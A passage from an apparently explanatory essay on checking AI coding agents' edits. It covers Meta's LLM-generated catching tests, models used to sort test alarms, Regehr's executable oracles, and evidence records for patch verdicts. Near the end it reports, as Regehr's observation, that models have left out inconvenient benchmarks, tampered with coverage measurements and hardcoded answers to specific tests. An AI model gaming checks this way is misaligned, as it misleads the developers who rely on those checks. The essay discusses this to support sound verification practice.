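| Two passed checks with independent errors | 94% | 6 | 19 | 10 | accept |

These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate two reasons for leaving an edit unresolved. After one pass, the developer only lacks evidence, which a second independent check could supply as well as a person could. If the doubt is about which spelling to keep, more tests won't help, and someone who knows what the user wants has to decide.

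### Meta's catching tests

When a company tests thousands of changes, sorting the alarms becomes a large job. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on how Meta sorts alarms from tests that an LLM writes for a single proposed change before it joins the main code. Most generated tests pass when written and are meant to catch later mistakes, but a catching test passes on the old code and is meant to fail on the change. A failure doesn't prove there is a bug, since most changes are supposed to alter the code's behaviour. The paper calls such a failure a weak catch, or a strong catch if it reveals a real bug.

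Another tool first selects the changes that seem most likely to cause serious failures. One of Meta's two methods for writing catching tests treats the change itself as a planted fault and asks for tests that distinguish it from the old code. The other method tries to work out what the change is for:

1. An LLM infers the intention from the code, title and summary of the change.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to carry out that intention could go wrong.
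3. It plants each of these mistakes in a copy of the old code.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty copies.
5. The system runs these tests on the real change and keeps the ones that fail.

Becker and colleagues compared these two methods with three that ignore the change. The five methods produced 22,126 tests, of which 231 (1%) were weak catches. The method that infers the intention produced a weak catch for 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 4.0% for the method that treats the change as a fault and 3.6% for ordinary generated tests, which only had to pass on the old code. A weak catch may be a false alarm, so these rates don't show how often each method's alarms are correct.

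Two kinds of filter then score each alarm. One applies rules based on patterns that engineers found by reading 600 weak catches. An alarm is probably false if the test runner broke, if the test used an incorrect stand-in for another part of the program, or if the test required a function to be called a specific number of times. It is more likely to be real if a refactoring changed any behaviour, or if a value went from true to false though nobody edited the expression that defines it.

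The other filter uses three models, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each receives the test, its failure log, the change and the inferred intention, and rates how likely the failure is to show an unexpected bug. The system takes the median rating and adds a separate score based on Llama's confidence in a yes-or-no answer. Discarding the alarms with the lowest scores reduced human reviewers' work by about 70%. The models were also right about more than 98% of the alarms they identified as false, but Becker and colleagues point out that nearly all the alarms were false, so calling every one false would have scored well too. They believe the filter discarded no real bugs.

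Engineers on the testing team reviewed the remaining alarms and decided which to send to the people who had written the changes. In September and October 2025 they contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a bug (19.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 34%), and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Of the other four, two led to defensive fixes and two were in changes that the engineers who wrote them abandoned. Nobody counted the bugs the tests missed.

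The system worked even though four out of five messages were false alarms, because the messages were easy to answer. The team described how the behaviour had changed and asked whether this was expected, instead of sending a failing test. Engineers needed a few minutes at most to dismiss an intended change. Becker and colleagues argue that a team can tolerate many more false alarms when the question is this simple, for example when an expression that used to be true is now false. A question about the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer to answer.

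The published figures don't support the claim in a Meta (2026) blog post that these tests require human review only when they catch a bug. 33 of the 41 engineers had to answer a question about a change that wasn't confirmed as a bug, and the testing team had already read many more alarms.

Meta's question works well when the intended behaviour is unsettled. An engineer usually knows what their own change was meant to do, but if an agent wrote the change, the question should go to whoever requested it. Like Testora, catching tests don't detect when an agent has changed nothing.

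### A model as adjudicator

A model can sort far more alarms than a person can, and much of the sorting doesn't depend on what the user intended. For instance, a model can tell from the log alone that a test runner crashed. Sorting becomes difficult when an alarm concerns a choice that the request leaves open.

For the input `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]`, the old names function returns both spellings. The assertion `"Ann" in result` therefore passes on the old code but fails on an edit that follows Reading B, while `"ann" in result` passes on the old code but fails on an edit that follows Reading A. If a system writes both tests, it will raise one alarm whichever reading the agent chose, and neither alarm is better supported than the other. If the model's judgement favours keeping the first spelling, it will probably treat a Reading A edit as intended and report a Reading B edit as a bug. The developer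 then sees a confident verdict based on the model's own reading.

One limitation Maaz and colleagues list is that their bug-finding agent can't tell a deliberate design from a fault. The agent reported a bug in `LookupDict`, part of the Python library requests, because it didn't behave like a dictionary. Its name suggests that it should, and so does its code, which builds on Python's dictionary type. But when a user raised the same complaint in 2022, the maintainer replied that it was never meant to work that way. The agent couldn't have worked this out from the code, but it could have found the reply by searching the project's old discussions.

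Taking the median of several models' ratings of the same alarm can hide a useful disagreement. Meta's system converts ratings of high, medium and low to 1, 0 and −1. If one model answers "high", one "medium" and one "low", the median is 0, the same as if all three had answered "medium". When the intended behaviour is unsettled, that split would be a good reason to ask the user.

The evidence that Meta's filters separate real bugs from false alarms is mixed. Becker and colleagues compared alarms on changes that reviewers had accepted with alarms on changes that were later abandoned, reverted or sent back for revision. With tests from the simpler method, all three scores (one rule-based and two model-based) rated alarms as real significantly more often in the second group, but with tests from the method that infers the intention, none did. The rule-based score also hardly agreed with the model-based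 ones. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters complement one another, which is possible, but a score that was mostly noise would disagree with the others too. In the calculation above, a second check helps only if it passes right edits more often than wrong ones, so being independent of the first check is not enough.

Human adjudicators also need clear criteria. Two members of Naziri's team classified failures separately, using criteria settled in advance, and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.69). Maaz and colleagues' reviewers agreed much less (0.31), but the two teams judged different material, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

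A developer can give a model similar rules. The model may reject an edit only if it quotes a sentence in the request, documentation or discussion that the edit contradicts, or gives an input for which the behaviour should not have changed. A program can confirm that the quotation exists and rerun the input. Any objection the model can't support in this way is marked unresolved. The model may still quote a real sentence that doesn't support its conclusion, but a person can check one sentence much faster than a whole edit.

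### Removing the agent's freedom to fail

Better checks would leave fewer alarms to sort. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) argues that developers can't trust an agent to do good work wherever it is free to do poor work. His answer is to "take away the freedom to do the job badly". For each aspect of the program that matters, the developer gives the agent an executable oracle, which is a tool that measures that aspect, such as a fuzzer, a verifier or a performance test.

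Regehr gives the example of a C compiler that Claude wrote. It passed a large existing test suite but still had 34 bugs that made it translate programs incorrectly. He believes the agent would have avoided them if it had worked with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate test programs for compilers. The compiler also produced slow code, and he speculates that counting the instructions executed would have led the agent to improve it.

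Regehr recommends using oracles that pull in opposite directions, because code can easily satisfy a single oracle without being useful. His group works on functions that a compiler uses to infer facts about a program's values, such as which bits of a number are always zero. Regehr gave OpenAI's Codex one tool that verified soundness (that the inferred facts are always true) and another that measured precision. Both were needed because a function can be sound by inferring nothing, and can easily be very precise if its claims are allowed to be false. He reports that Codex then wrote better functions than any he had seen in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, or in his group's earlier work. He gives no measurements, so the evidence is his expert judgement.

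P1 to P3, the three postconditions for the names function, work in the same way. An empty list passes P1 but fails P2, and the unchanged function passes P2 but fails P1. Few bad edits would pass all three conditions.

The oracles also leave the agent free to keep either spelling. Meeting Regehr's goal of zero degrees of freedom, which he describes as an aspiration, would take one more oracle that requires the first spelling. The agent could then no longer choose, but if the user wanted the last spelling, any edit that passed every check would be wrong because of the oracle author's mistake.

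Regehr's argument works for compilers because the C language defines what a program should do, so it is clear what it means for a compiler to do its job badly. He acknowledges that some freedoms have no good oracle, including software architecture, unnecessary complexity and the polish of a user interface. By contrast, an oracle for the spelling in the names example takes only one line of code, but nobody knows which spelling it should require.

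For such choices, reporting what the agent did is better than forbidding it. A short script could run the edit on `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` and show the user the result without passing or failing it. Regehr also advises telling the agent which requirements are hard and which are soft. A soft requirement, such as speed, can give way to something more important, but it is still clear which direction is better. The choice of spelling shouldn't be treated as a soft requirement, because no spelling is known to be better until the user states a preference.

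Regehr wants the agent to run these tools while it works, which means it can see the checks. He has seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, tamper with coverage measurements and write the answers to specific tests into the program. He recommends watching the agent and inspecting its work.

### The record of a decision

A verdict is hard to review later if the only record of it is the word "passed". Wu and colleagues propose an evidence profile with five dimensions for each decision about a patch. The table shows an example profile for an invented edit that follows Reading B.

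| Dimension | What to record | Entry for the names edit |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote each test, when, and what the agent saw | The agent wrote and ran three tests. The developer wrote P1 to P3 before the edit and ran them after the agent had finished. The agent saw neither them nor their results. |
| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and properties the checks covered | P1 to P3 on 1,000 lists with a case variant, and comparison with the old function on 1,000 lists without one. All names used English letters. The developer ran "straße" and "STRASSE" separately and didn't test stray spaces. |
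| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results came from and what they share with the edit | P1 came from the request, and P2 and P3 from the old function's behaviour. The agent and the developer worked from the same sentence. No reference fix existed. |
| Execution integrity | Versions, skipped tests, errors and repeated runs | Both versions ran in separate containers. All 2,000 lists ran without a timeout. As a test of the setup, the old function failed P1. |
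| Label adjudication | The verdict, its evidence and any disagreement | No settled requirement failed. The edit returns `["ann", "Bo"]` for `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` and keeps both "straße" and "STRASSE". Verdict: unresolved, with both questions sent to the user. |

The profile's dimensions aren't combined into a single score, because strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Here, 2,000 clean runs provide no evidence about which spelling the user wants. For a live edit, Wu and colleagues also want the record to include what was used in place of a reference fix.

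Wu and colleagues' reporting protocol adds the number of candidate edits, the rule for choosing among them, the feedback the agent received and the resources spent on checking. An edit that passed only on the twentieth attempt is more suspect than one that passed on the first, since the 19 failures suggest the task was difficult for the agent. For the names edit, the record might list one candidate, no feedback from the developer's checks, and 15 minutes of the developer's time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether keeping such records improves decisions.

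Suppose the user replies that later entries correct earlier ones, so the last spelling should survive. The developer adds a test that expects `["ann", "Bo"]` and records the reply as the test's source. If the user had wanted the first spelling, the developer would have rejected the same edit, even though it passed every check. The question about ß is still open, so the verdict remains unresolved until the user answers it or an authorised person accepts the edit with that choice noted.
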